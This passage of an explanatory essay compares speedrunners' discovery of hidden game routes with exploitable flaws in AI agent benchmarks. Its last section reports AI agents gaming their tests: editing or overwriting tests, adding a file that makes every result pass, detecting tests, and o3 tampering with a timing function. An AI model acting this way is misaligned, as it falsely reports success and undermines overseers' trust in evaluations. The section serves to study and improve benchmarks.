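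Böhme's formulas assume that the chance of finding each species stays about the same throughout the search. Böhme found the estimates still worked fairly well on six programs, because AFL's behavior changes less and less as a run goes on. But they failed to predict sudden progress. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolation predicted 71.7% after another five minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%.

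Other researchers question how reliable such estimates are. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that earlier work showed existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs when a fuzzer learns from its results. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can check an estimate against the true total, because it is impossible to establish for any nontrivial program. To get around this, they proposed generating large artificial programs whose true totals are known by design, and analyzing the same run twice, in blocks of, say, 15 minutes and then 60 minutes. The choice of block length shouldn't matter, so if the estimates differ widely, they are unreliable.

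A more basic problem with glitch records is that hardly anyone writes down repeat discoveries. The 237 glitches that Forward and colleagues studied came from a wiki that lists each glitch once, however many people have run into it. If that list were treated as a sample, every glitch would appear exactly once, and the Good–Turing formula would give a 100% chance that the next one is new. But repeats do happen. Two *Wind Waker* players found the same way to hover three years apart, which is known only because someone later noticed the forgotten post.

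The result also depends on what counts as one glitch. *Wind Waker* players got past the barrier with a bomb's push and with a sword slash. These could count as two glitches, or as two uses of the same gap between walls. Counting them separately produces more glitches seen only once, which raises both estimates.

Two groups of hunters who didn't share their results could produce better data. If one group found 40 glitches, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists, then the first group found 40% of what the second did. It probably also found about 40% of all the glitches, which would put the total at around 100. Glitch hunters rarely work this way because they make progress by building on each other's posts. If both groups tended to look in the same places, their finds would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

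Even perfect records would cover only what the searchers were able to find. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh. Searchers using one input per frame could have found the same routes any number of times without getting any hint of the 0.78-second run of *Super Mario Bros. 3*.

### Why finds can continue for decades

Species counts require a list of repeat finds, but the pace of finds also gives some information. Brady, Anderson and Ball studied how the pace of finding faults changes as people test a large program and fix each one (*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, 1999).

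If a fraction E of all tests would trigger a particular fault, the chance that the fault survives t tests is e^(−Et), which falls quickly once t is larger than 1/E. A program with many faults can improve more slowly. An earlier review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that the chance of the next test failing fell only as k/t, where k is a constant, so ten times as much testing made the program only ten times as reliable.

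The reason is that some faults are far rarer than others. A program might have 100 faults that each show up about once in 10 tests, 100 that show up once in 100 tests, 100 that show up once in 1,000, and so on. After 1,000 tests, the testers have found practically all of the two easiest groups and more than half of the next, but very few of the rest. At any point, the faults they are finding are mostly those that show up about once in as many tests as they have already done, so each new group takes ten times as many tests as the last.

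To get the number of finds between two times, add up the rate k/t over the period:

finds from t₁ to t₂ = k × ln(t₂/t₁)

The expected number of finds between two times depends only on the ratio of those times. If searchers make a steady number of attempts each year, years 20 to 40 bring as many finds as years 10 to 20, because total searching doubles in both periods. That number is k ln 2, or about 0.69k. For example, if players found 10 routes in years 10 to 20, k would be about 14.4, and they could expect 10 more by year 40 and another 10 by year 80. The pace would fall from 1.4 finds a year in year 10 to 0.36 in year 40, or about one every two years and nine months.

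So a long quiet stretch late in a game's life doesn't mean that players have found nearly everything. But the law predicts only the pace of finds, not how many are left. In the same example, players would make 46 more finds after year 40 if the law held until year 1,000, and 146 more if it held until year one million. The first 40 years would look the same in both cases.

Brady and colleagues also proved that k/t is the slowest possible decline over the range they studied. They call this "Murphy's law" in their title, meaning that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests. The decline could be faster if most of a program's faults were about equally hard to find, since the finds would then come in a burst and stop. The law also requires a large program with many faults, and they expect a system with only a few to follow the faster exponential curve. The law is therefore more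 plausible for *Ocarina of Time* than for a 40 KB cartridge. Even in the IBM data, the pattern behind the law held for the rarer faults but not for the common ones.

In this law, t counts tests, not years. Far more people were searching *Super Mario Bros.* in its fourth decade than in its first, and they had better tools. If the total amount of searching doubles every few years, the law predicts finds at a steady rate.

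Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found nearly the same curve when they studied how much more fuzzers would find with more computers. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 programs with two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. They modeled the extra machines rather than adding them, treating a run on twice as many machines as the same run at twice the speed. This assumes no time is lost to coordination, so their estimates of how many machines are needed are optimistic.

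Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, often by about two. Böhme and Falk imagine a case in which Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding anything. Google rents 100 times as many for a month and finds five critical bugs. After it fixes them, an attacker who wants to find five more would need at least another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines.

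The same would apply to a fuzzer searching for glitches in a game. If going from 5 processor cores to 50 revealed six new glitches, going to 500 would reveal about six more. This makes brute force a poor way to find all of a game's hidden routes. It also means that if a large search finds nothing, a slightly larger one probably won't find anything either, even if many routes remain.

### What world records add

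Speedrunners keep much better records of their times than of their glitches. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, analyzed 1,731 world records in 25 categories of popular games. They found that the improvements shrink according to a power law. In the average category, the typical size of the nth improvement is roughly

8.3% × n^(−0.93)

This gives about 8% for the first improvement, 1% for the tenth and 0.2% for the fiftieth. Individual records vary around these figures, with 95% falling in a range whose top is about 54 times its bottom. The model still forecasts records somewhat better than assuming they won't change, with a typical error eight weeks ahead of 3.17% rather than 3.99%.

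The exponent in the formula determines whether the times are approaching a limit. If it is below −1, the record settles at some time above zero. If it is −1 or higher, the formula eventually takes the record to zero, which is impossible in a real game, so the pattern would have to break at some point. The estimate is −0.93, with a margin of error from −1.01 to −0.86. Because that range includes values on both sides of −1, 1,731 records are not enough to tell whether the typical category is near its limit.

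Most records come from playing a known route better, so the power law mainly describes practice. New routes show up as what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, where slow progress suddenly becomes fast. Trend breaks occurred in only a few of their 25 categories, too few to model, so they left them out.

A model based on ordinary records is of little use for predicting the discovery of a new kind of route. In *Ocarina of Time*, the first route straight to the credits cut the time by 23%. If that had been the fiftieth record in an average category, the improvement would have been about 100 times the typical size. Even allowing for differences between categories, the fitted model would give an improvement that large a chance of less than one in 10,000.

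Erdil and Sevilla also tested the idea that each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. If so, each record would be harder to beat than the last, and the wait for the next one should grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Instead, the waits stay roughly constant or grow slowly. One explanation in the economics literature is that progress comes from combining known recipes. N recipes have 2^N combinations, so each new recipe doubles the number to try. Glitch hunters combine tricks in a similar way, as in the moat door route. Erdil and Sevilla aren't convinced by this explanation, because a model that lets the rate of attempts vary freely can fit almost any history. More runners and better practice methods could explain the steady waits just as well.

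### When the search changes

All these models assume that people keep searching in roughly the same way. Glitch hunters don't, because a new tool or idea can send them to a different part of the game.

Brady and colleagues show that if testers try only one part of a program, the k in the k/t law reflects the size of that part, and testers learn practically nothing about the rest. They had seen this in their own work. A debugging team would improve a program quickly at first and then reach diminishing returns, but another tester who then received the program often found important bugs quite quickly.

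In 2019, *Ocarina of Time* players with better tools turned an old curiosity into code execution in about a month. A forecast based on the pace of finds up to 2018 would have missed this, just as Böhme's extrapolation missed AFL's jump at the 15-minute mark.

A single fact can change the odds just as much. Once OnehundredthCoin knew that *Super Mario Bros.* executed the squid's height as an instruction, it took only 256 tests to reach a step that would practically never have been reached by chance. The k/t model cannot represent this because it gives every fault a fixed rate.

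Directed search can make an estimate too high or too low. Hunters search hardest where the reward is greatest, so they may find the most useful routes early and leave less to find in the rest of the game than their success suggests. They also leave some areas almost unsearched, as they did with the disk version's Minus World before threecreepio investigated it. No formula could have shown whether that area was empty or just neglected.

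A lower bound based on repeated finds is therefore more useful than a forecast based on the rate of finds. The bound covers only routes that current methods can find, but a new method usually adds routes to the total without removing any. A falling rate is harder to interpret because it can mean that the routes are running out, that the remaining ones are harder to find, or that the hunters have moved on to another game.

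New tools can also expose old flaws in ordinary software, as Claude did in Glenn Fiedler's network libraries. But a rise in the number of flaws reported each year wouldn't be enough to show how many had gone unnoticed before, because the number also rises when programmers release new code with new flaws or when more people report what they find. To measure the stock of old flaws, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered its program and count only those that predate the new tools. Console games avoid this problem. The code on a *Super Mario Bros.* cartridge hasn't changed since it left the factory, so every glitch that players find in it has been there from the start.

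### What proofs about Mario can settle

A proof would be better than an estimate. Computer scientists have proved results about many Mario games, including all five in the table above. *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2016 result on the original game to 13 others. Of the 16 two-dimensional Mario games the paper lists, 14 are now known to be PSPACE-hard, which means that deciding whether Mario can finish a level is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The paper proves only a weaker form of hardness for *Super Mario Land* and *Super Mario Run*.

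Most of the proofs build a kind of door out of ordinary parts of the game. In the version for *The Lost Levels*, a spiky enemy walks back and forth on one side of a fire that it can cross but Mario can't. When the enemy is on the left, it blocks the passage Mario needs. Mario can open the door by hitting a brick under the enemy, which bounces it to the other side. A second route makes him bounce it back, which closes the door. The enemy's position stores one bit, open or closed, and a level with enough of these doors can represent any problem in the class.

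The researchers design the levels in these proofs themselves instead of using Nintendo's, and they remove the limits on a level's size and the number of objects in it. In most of the games, they also let the screen be as large as the whole level, so that no enemy drops out of memory by going off-screen, and they set an enormous time limit or none. "Hard" then describes how quickly the work grows as the levels get larger.

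The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to analyze a cartridge with 32 fixed levels, because the cartridge doesn't grow. Whether it allows code execution with the controllers alone is a trivial question in the formal sense. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" solves it instantly, though nobody knows which is correct.

The undecidability results have the same limitation, because they assume unlimited enemies. In Demaine and colleagues' proof for the *New Super Mario Bros.* games, the number of enemies piled up in one place serves as a counter, and a few counters are enough to imitate any computer. In the Wii game, the whole machine fits on a single screen. The paper leaves the question of undecidability open for older games such as *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World*, which also have ways of producing endless enemies.

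The theorems make it unrealistic to expect a general tool that can quickly determine everything a player can do in any Mario level, of any size. Proving that a particular cartridge has no hidden routes left would require using the details of that cartridge. The theorems don't establish how many hidden routes it has, or whether it has any.

Like game designers' barriers, the proofs can also fail when players find an unintended way through. A 2014 proof that *Super Mario Bros.* is hard fails if Mario can use known glitches. Demaine and colleagues designed the new levels in their 2016 paper to work even if he clips through walls or, while small, jumps through a brick with a monster standing on it. The 2024 team tested most of its doors in the original games and deliberately tried to misuse them. It also had to ensure that Mario never carries a power-up, since power-ups break many of the designs.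 If players find another way through a wall, some of the doors may stop working, and the researchers will have to build new ones.

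## Do the findings apply beyond old console games?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from console games of the 1980s and 1990s, which is a good reason to hesitate before generalizing. The consoles run any byte as an instruction, the programmers worked close to the hardware, and the makers rarely fixed anything after release. The best-known finds also come from the games that people have searched hardest. These objections matter a lot for some kinds of route and very little for others.

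### Which mistakes cause glitches

Forward and colleagues set out to learn whether glitches in old games come from the same mistakes as faults in other software. They took their 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki and matched each to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the programming mistakes that cause faults. One researcher sorted the glitches in the three two-dimensional games and another sorted those in *Super Mario 64*. A third merged the results, and the team discussed the categories until everyone agreed. They then grouped the entries into broader families:

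| Kind of mistake | *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) | *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) | *Super Mario World* (1990) | *Super Mario 64* (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input and numbers | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) |
| Timing and leftover state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) |
| Poor handling of unusual situations | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) |
| Faulty game logic | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) |
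| Badly drawn level boundaries | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) |
| Misuse of another routine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| All glitches | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 |

The first family includes numbers too large for a byte and lookups past the end of a table. *Super Mario Bros. 3* has a typical case of leftover state. If Mario uses a warp whistle while on a boat, he can walk on the sea when he arrives, apparently because the game never clears the flag that lets him cross water.

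Input errors fell from 50% of the list to 5%, while timing and state errors rose from 28% to 54%. Forward and colleagues attribute the fall to Nintendo's growing experience and its move from assembly to C, and the rise to the larger amount of state in later games. They assume that *Super Mario World* was already written in C, which is doubtful because studios normally wrote Super Nintendo games in assembly. A different researcher sorted the errors in *Super Mario 64*, which may explain some of the last change. But input errors had already fallen from 50% to 14% across the three games that one person sorted.

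This change matters for newer software because modern programming tools automatically catch many unchecked numbers and lookups, but far fewer errors of timing and leftover state, which became more common as the games grew.

About three quarters of the glitches fit entries written for ordinary software. The other 58 needed seven new categories:

| New category | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | Mario throws a shell through a steep slope |
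| Correct but surprising behavior | 14 | Mario gets too far ahead of a scrolling screen, enters a pipe and then dies |
| Entity limit | 9 | A piranha plant is invisible because too many objects are on screen |
| State exit too early | 5 | Mario jumps off a turtle shell at once, and the level's music restarts |
| Incorrectly shared behavior | 5 | A flying bullet acts as a lift |
| Improper correction of an illegal state | 3 | The game pushes Mario out of a wall on the far side |
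| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | A growing vine stops when it scrolls off the screen |

Forward and colleagues expect most of these categories, except bad boundaries, to have counterparts in other software. Most software doesn't move a character around a space. Boundary errors do occur in games other than Mario, though. An earlier survey of 751 glitches in 155 games, by Bainbridge and Bainbridge, has a similar category.

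The percentages are rough because they come from a fan wiki and from causes inferred from what appears on screen. The study also counts all glitches, most of which don't open a route. It gives good reason to think that programmers make the same mistakes in other software, but it can't show how often those mistakes combine into a route.

Games also tend to keep running when the player does something strange, whereas other programs often reject the action or crash, as Forward and colleagues point out. Glitch hunters depend on this tolerance because their routes continue from the strange state. But a program can reject only what it can detect as wrong. When Mario stands behind a star door without the stars, every byte in memory has a legal value, so even a stricter program would detect no error unless its programmer had added a check for exactly that situation.

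### What memory protection stops

The strongest objection is that modern computers have defenses against arbitrary code execution that old consoles lacked. The operating system marks each area of memory as data or as code, and the processor won't run anything marked as data. The system also loads programs at random addresses, so an attacker doesn't know which address to make the processor jump to. Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, also check every lookup. If a program tries to read entry 35 of a list with eight entries, it stops with an error instead of reading memory past the end of the list.

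Most of the code execution described so far would fail under these rules. The overflow in *The Lost Levels* would stop at the end of the list of enemy slots, and the processor would never run a squid's height. Other routes would be less affected. Nobody has rebuilt the old games to check, but the results follow from how each route works:

| Route | If the processor refused to run data | If the language checked every lookup and pointer |
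|---|---|---|
| Rabbit clip through the 30-star door | Works | Works |
| Wall clip in 1-2, then the middle pipe to World 5 | Works | Works |
| Wall clip in 1-2, then the first pipe to the Minus World | Works | The game stops with an error |
| Stray write to the level number in *Prince of Persia* | Works | The game stops or never makes the write |
| Charging Chuck in *Super Mario World* | Fails | Fails |

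The two pipes in 1-2 show that bounds checks would stop some glitches but not others. For both pipes, the game reads the wrong row of the table of destinations. For the middle pipe it finds a 5, which is a valid world number, so a check would not help. For the first pipe it finds a 36, which causes a problem only when the game looks for World 36 past the end of a list, where a check could stop it. The wrong warp from the Deku Tree to the final tower is like the middle pipe, because record 599 is a valid entry that belongs to another place.

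The Mario study suggests that most glitches fall on the safe side of this line for the player. Only 10 of the 237 glitches are in the categories for reading or writing outside an area of memory, though the true number may be higher because the researchers didn't inspect the code. None of the 10 is in *Super Mario 64*, where players cut the number of stars needed to finish the game from 70 to none entirely by moving Mario to places he shouldn't have been able to reach.

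Protection also makes code execution harder without ruling it out. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien describes a long history of defenders publishing new protections and attackers finding ways around them. When processors began blocking data from being run as code, for example, attackers learned to string together fragments of the program's own code. Speedrunners attack the same program repeatedly, and Dullien doubts that adding more and more randomness will hold off attackers who do that, because they need to work out a method only once.

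Modern games still have memory errors. The faults that Claude found in Glenn Fiedler's network libraries were in hundreds of released games. So the objection is a good reason to expect code execution much less often in protected software, and less often still in memory-safe programs, but it gives little reason to expect fewer sequence breaks or wrong warps.

### The games people chose to search

The famous cases are a biased sample. People write about a game's hidden routes after someone finds one, and they search most in games they love. Researchers also favor well-studied games. Forward and colleagues picked their four games partly because decades of study had documented plenty of glitches in them. Thousands of console games have no known code execution, and we can't tell from the famous cases what share of them allow it.

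Those thousands of games aren't good evidence in the other direction, because hardly anyone has examined most of them. A fair measurement would require picking games at random from a console's catalog, giving each the same amount of expert searching, and reporting the failures along with the finds. Nobody seems to have done this, so ais523's guess that almost every game allows code execution remains untested. The known cases show only that a small program can contain such a route and that the route can go unnoticed for decades.

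An easier test for sequence breaks is to pick a game before its release, when nobody can know what players will find. The remake of *Ocarina of Time* comes close to such a test. It also addresses two of the other objections, since it runs on a current console and its makers patch it.

### The *Ocarina of Time* remake

Nintendo released the remake for the Switch 2 on November 5, 2026. 80 Level's *Ocarina of Time on Switch 2* lists manual jumping, sprinting and free camera control among its additions. These additions changed the rules that the old tricks depended on. For instance, Link used to jump automatically when he ran off a ledge, and GamesRadar+'s *Zelda* reports that methods relying on this had changed.

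Within days of the Ocarina of Time remake's launch, players had found new glitches to replace the old ones. A runner reached the credits in about four and a half hours on the day after launch, according to Norman (2026, *Speedrunners Didn't Take Long To Find New Ways To Break Ocarina*). Soon afterward, ZFG found that Link could be thrown high into the air if he was positioned carefully around a magic bean flower. Others got a similar jump from inside an open chest, which Link can step into in the remake. Players also made Link jump indefinitely by switching between two items in midair. By November 8, Kotzer reports, they could beat the Shadow Temple as child Link, although it is meant for adult Link. They had one obstacle left before the trick would be useful in a speedrun.

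Nobody has published the causes of these glitches in detail. Their effects look like those of familiar collision and state errors, and none of these reports mentions code execution.

Nintendo released version 1.1.2 three weeks after launch. My Nintendo News' *Zelda* (2026) describes it as mostly a fix for one event that players couldn't complete, plus some unspecified fixes. According to *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026), a report on the small fan site Gaming Reinvented, the unspecified fixes removed the main jumping glitches and a wrong warp that players triggered by reloading an automatic save near the end of the escape from Ganondorf's castle. Runners could no longer leave the opening forest without beating the Deku Tree, enter the Shadow Temple early, or get the Mirror Shield early, and every existing speedrun route stopped working.

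At least two tricks survived. In one, Link talks to the shopkeeper of a treasure chest minigame from the edge of the area where the man responds, which lets Link leave while the game still registers him as playing. Players built on this to reach a second glitch. They escaped from a scene in which a potion seller asks Link to catch a bug, then used another bug to summon the seller somewhere else. This pushed Link out of bounds and let him skip about 90% of the Shadow Temple.

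Version 1.1.3 followed on December 1. Its notes mention only a problem with recording times, but Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026) found that Nintendo had also made the shopkeeper's area smaller. This removed the minigame escape and everything that depended on it. Three days later, Qué!'s *Los speedrunners de Zelda Ocarina of Time, en pie de guerra* (2026) reported that runners were already looking for another exploit.

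The remake's first players included some of the most experienced glitch hunters in the world, who had studied the original for years. In a less popular game, the same faults might have stayed hidden for a decade. The early finds were probably the easy ones, so they don't show how many hard ones remain. Still, the remake suggests that sequence breaks aren't limited to primitive consoles, since players were flying over its barriers by the first weekend even though Nintendo had 28 years of published glitches to learn from.

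Forward and colleagues looked briefly at the wiki's glitches for *Super Mario Maker 2* (2019), which imitates the early Mario games without sharing their code. They found clips through surfaces and odd interactions between Mario, enemies and slopes, much like those in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985).

Patching is a limited answer to hidden routes because developers can deliberately fix only what somebody has found. A repair at the source, like the smaller shopkeeper area, may also close routes that nobody knew about, but new code can open others. Patching mainly shortens how long players can use a route once it is known. A route found in a cartridge game stays usable, while a runner who updates the remake may lose one within days.

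### Weird machines

Dullien's paper offers a general explanation of why small faults can give someone so much control. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* dates the paper to 2017 and traces the term "weird machine" to a talk about attacks on software.

Dullien starts with the program that the developer had in mind. It is a state machine, and it has only the states that the developer meant it to have. The real program imitates this intended machine on a real processor, whose memory can hold vastly more settings. He divides those settings into three groups:

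- Sane states correspond to a state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur briefly on the way from one sane state to another, and they always lead there whatever the user does.
- Weird states are all the rest.

In the rule s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t)), F gives a next state for every setting of memory, including the weird ones. So if a mistake puts the game into a weird state, the program keeps applying its ordinary steps, now to data they were never meant for. The player still supplies the inputs u, and each one changes the weird state in a definite way. The inputs have in effect become instructions for a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls the weird machine.

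In his account, an exploit is a program for the weird machine. The attacker picks a suitable sane state, enters the weird state, and then sends the inputs that break a security rule. Glitch hunters do the same when they arrange objects on the screen, trigger the fault, and enter a payload. They also face the difficulty he describes of having to discover what the instructions do before they can write anything with them.

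On a strict reading, many sequence breaks also lead to weird states. For example, the designers of *Super Mario 64* never intended Mario to be behind the 30-star door without the stars. Memory protection would not block this route, because it prevents data from being run as code and the route never does that.

Dullien makes the same point with a program much simpler than a game, a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret back, and the server deletes the pair. Both numbers have 32 bits, so each guess at a password has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

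He wrote two versions and gave the attacker an unrealistically strong power. The attacker may pause the server once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of its memory outside the processor's registers.

The first version stores the pairs in a plain row. Flipping a bit changes one password or one secret, but the server still reads passwords as passwords and secrets as secrets. Dullien proves that an ordinary user could achieve anything the bit-flipper can by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. Used as guesses, those messages would have about a one in 430,000 chance of success, so the flip gives no real advantage.

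The second version is more efficient. It stores each pair with the address of the next one, so the server can follow the chain instead of searching the whole row. This version falls to a single flipped bit:

1. The attacker stores a few pairs next to the victim's, then flips a bit so that one address points one cell too far.
2. The server now reads the attacker's own secret as if it were a password. The attacker sends that number, and the server accepts it.
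3. The server deletes what it takes to be a pair. In doing so, it writes the number 12 over the victim's password.
4. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

The processor runs only the server's own code, in its normal order. The attack works because the server mistakenly uses one kind of number as another, as *Super Mario Bros.* does when it uses part of an address as a level code.

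The two versions do the same job, and only one is vulnerable. Dullien concludes that unexploitable software is possible but that most complex programs are exploitable if the attacker has enough time to prepare. He adds that experts often misjudge particular faults. Large parts of the security community thought that certain bugs in the Sendmail and Apache server programs were harmless, and attackers then exploited them. Speedrunners made the same kind of mistake about the moat door and about code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*

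His proof doesn't apply directly to games. It covers one security rule and one flipped bit in a tiny program. His attacker is also given the fault, while a player has to cause it by pressing buttons, which was the hard part in *The Lost Levels*.

### What a proof can exclude

Programmers have proved much larger programs correct. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls which memory other programs may use. When its makers first reported the proof, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, making it roughly as long as *Super Mario Bros.* They wrote an exact specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code always follows it. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, later extended the proof to the finished binary, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

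According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the proof rules out whole classes of common mistakes, including buffer overflows like the one in *The Lost Levels*.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The seL4 project's assumptions cover the assembly code, the startup code, the interface to the machine, the hardware, and direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device use memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that anyone who uses DMA devices must also verify the software that controls them. The proof of confidentiality doesn't cover leaks through timing. The project advises worried readers to look at the assumptions, because they are "much more likely to cause problems" than the proof.

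The 0.78-second run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* exploits this kind of gap. To prove that the controller-reading loop ends, a programmer would have to assume that two readings in a row eventually agree. That assumption would have seemed safe before TAS authors built a run that violates it.

A specification can also permit behavior its writers don't want. Trustworthy Systems warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover. If the specification for *Super Mario Bros.* included the rule that moves Mario backward out of walls, a proof would confirm that the wall clip works as specified. A proof also wouldn't rule out Samus's six-bomb jump in *Metroid Prime*, which requires no fault.

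To rule out a sequence break, the developers would have to state a rule, such as "Mario is never in this room with fewer than 30 stars", and prove that it holds in every state the player can reach. They can do this only for the barriers and rules they think of. A simpler precaution is to check the star count again inside the room, which would stop any player who got through the door without enough stars, even by a method nobody has found yet. But it would not stop a player who can reach the next area without entering the room.

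### A game with no hidden routes

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden routes, and anyone can verify this by listing every position. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, boards. Only 5,478 of these can occur in play. A short program can find them by starting with the empty board and trying every legal move until each game is over, and it can check each position for three in a row.

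Tic-tac-toe differs from a platform game in more than size. Its whole goal is three in a row, and the rules allow any order of legal moves that produces it, so a player can surprise an opponent but can't win in an unintended way. The designers of *Super Mario Bros.* wanted the player to travel through the levels and rescue the princess, but the program plays the ending whenever certain bytes have certain values. Those values are a proxy for completing the journey, so if another sequence of inputs can set them, the player gets the ending without it.

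Developers who listed every state of a platform game would find its unintended routes, but they would still have to close them. Listing every state of tic-tac-toe shows that it has no unintended routes.

However, the list covers only the rules on paper, and a tic-tac-toe cartridge could have bugs like any other program. Suppose it stored the player's cursor position in a byte and didn't check that the value was between 0 and 8. Some sequence of button presses might then write an X outside the board, perhaps over the byte that records who has won.

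A careful programmer could still examine every state of such a cartridge if it stored very little. With 5,478 boards, nine cursor positions and one byte for the buttons held on the last frame, it would have at most 12.6 million states. A one-byte timer could raise this to 3.2 billion, which an ordinary computer can check. If four more bytes varied independently, a computer checking a billion states a second would need about 440 years to check them all.

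## Test environments for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or use websites over many steps. Developers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, to compare agents. Each task has an environment for the agent to work in and a scoring program that checks whether it succeeded. An agent that gets the score in a way the designers did not intend is like a speedrunner using a wrong warp. Researchers call this reward hacking, because developers also use such scores as rewards when they train models.

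The history of speedrunning suggests an argument about these environments:

1. A small program that never changed, and that people searched for decades, still contained routes its experts thought impossible.
2. An agent's test environment is larger and newer than that program, and fewer people have searched it.
3. A larger, newer and less searched environment is at least as likely to contain routes its designers have not listed.

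If all three are true, the designers of agent tests should expect such routes.

Experts wrongly ruled out the moat door in *Super Mario 64* and code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*, though few people had seriously searched the latter game's disk version. These cases show that experts can be wrong when they confidently call something impossible, but they don't show how often this happens.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 long programming tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language. The agent works inside a copy of a Linux system with at least 8 GB of memory, about four million times the RAM of an NES. It can type any command, and 14 of the tasks allow internet access. Eleven people wrote the tasks. Reviewers typically watched three trial runs of each task and had another agent search for ways to cheat.

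It is less obvious that size and newness lead to more hidden routes. In the Mario games, the number of known glitches grew much more slowly than the code. Most of an agent's environment has no effect on the agent's score. Designers can also run the scoring program on a separate machine, which makers of cartridge games couldn't do. The analogy can't settle the question, but researchers have searched agent benchmarks directly.

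### Audits of agent benchmarks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks. In seven, they found tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. They also found scoring flaws in seven of the ten.

One of the ten, τ-bench, has the agent handle requests from airline customers. The designers made 38% of the requests impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, to see whether the agent would refuse. For these, the scoring program checks that the bookings are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them all and scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

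In SWE-Lancer, another of the ten, the designers put the tests in a password-protected archive so that agents couldn't read them. They overlooked that an agent can overwrite the tests without the password. An agent can score 100% by replacing them with a test that always passes.

Some flaws in a test environment lower an agent's score instead of raising it. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section.

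In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search for flaws in benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a program that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to an agent in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, and it got a nearly perfect score on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

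SWE-bench gives agents real bug reports and tests their repairs. Before running the tests, it restores the test files on a fixed list, in case the agent has changed them, but it leaves any new files alone. The testing software automatically loads files with a certain name, so a new nine-line file with that name can turn every result into a pass.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in individual tasks. They took 1,860 tasks in which agents work at a command line and added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed 331 tasks (18%) as hackable. Most often, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. This percentage is much lower than one might expect from BenchJack's results, because BenchJack could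 attack machinery that all of a benchmark's tasks share. Designers have to repair faults in individual tasks one by one.

These audits support the conclusion better than the speedrunning analogy does. They also make it less mysterious, since most of the flaws are familiar types that an experienced reviewer could have listed. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws they found into eight types.

Some evidence suggests that such lists are missing types. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tried to classify 419 exploits by agents according to the condition that made each one possible, but could not classify 43% of them. In about half of the unclassified cases, the agent had relied on something that the scoring program ignored. In about a fifth of the unclassified cases, the scoring program unpacked the agent's submission in a way that could run instructions stored inside it, a cause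 the researchers had not anticipated. This is arbitrary code execution in the speedrunner's sense, with the submission in place of the controller bytes.

### How often agents take the unintended route

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how willing agents are to cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. It altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify that a function should return 2 for a certain input, while the test requires 3. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

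The researchers told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one value in the tests had been altered, and on 54% of those with a pair of contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one altered test value, it cheated on 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test, or that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer based on the count.

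Agents had also cheated on solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite a June 2025 report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the function that timed its program.

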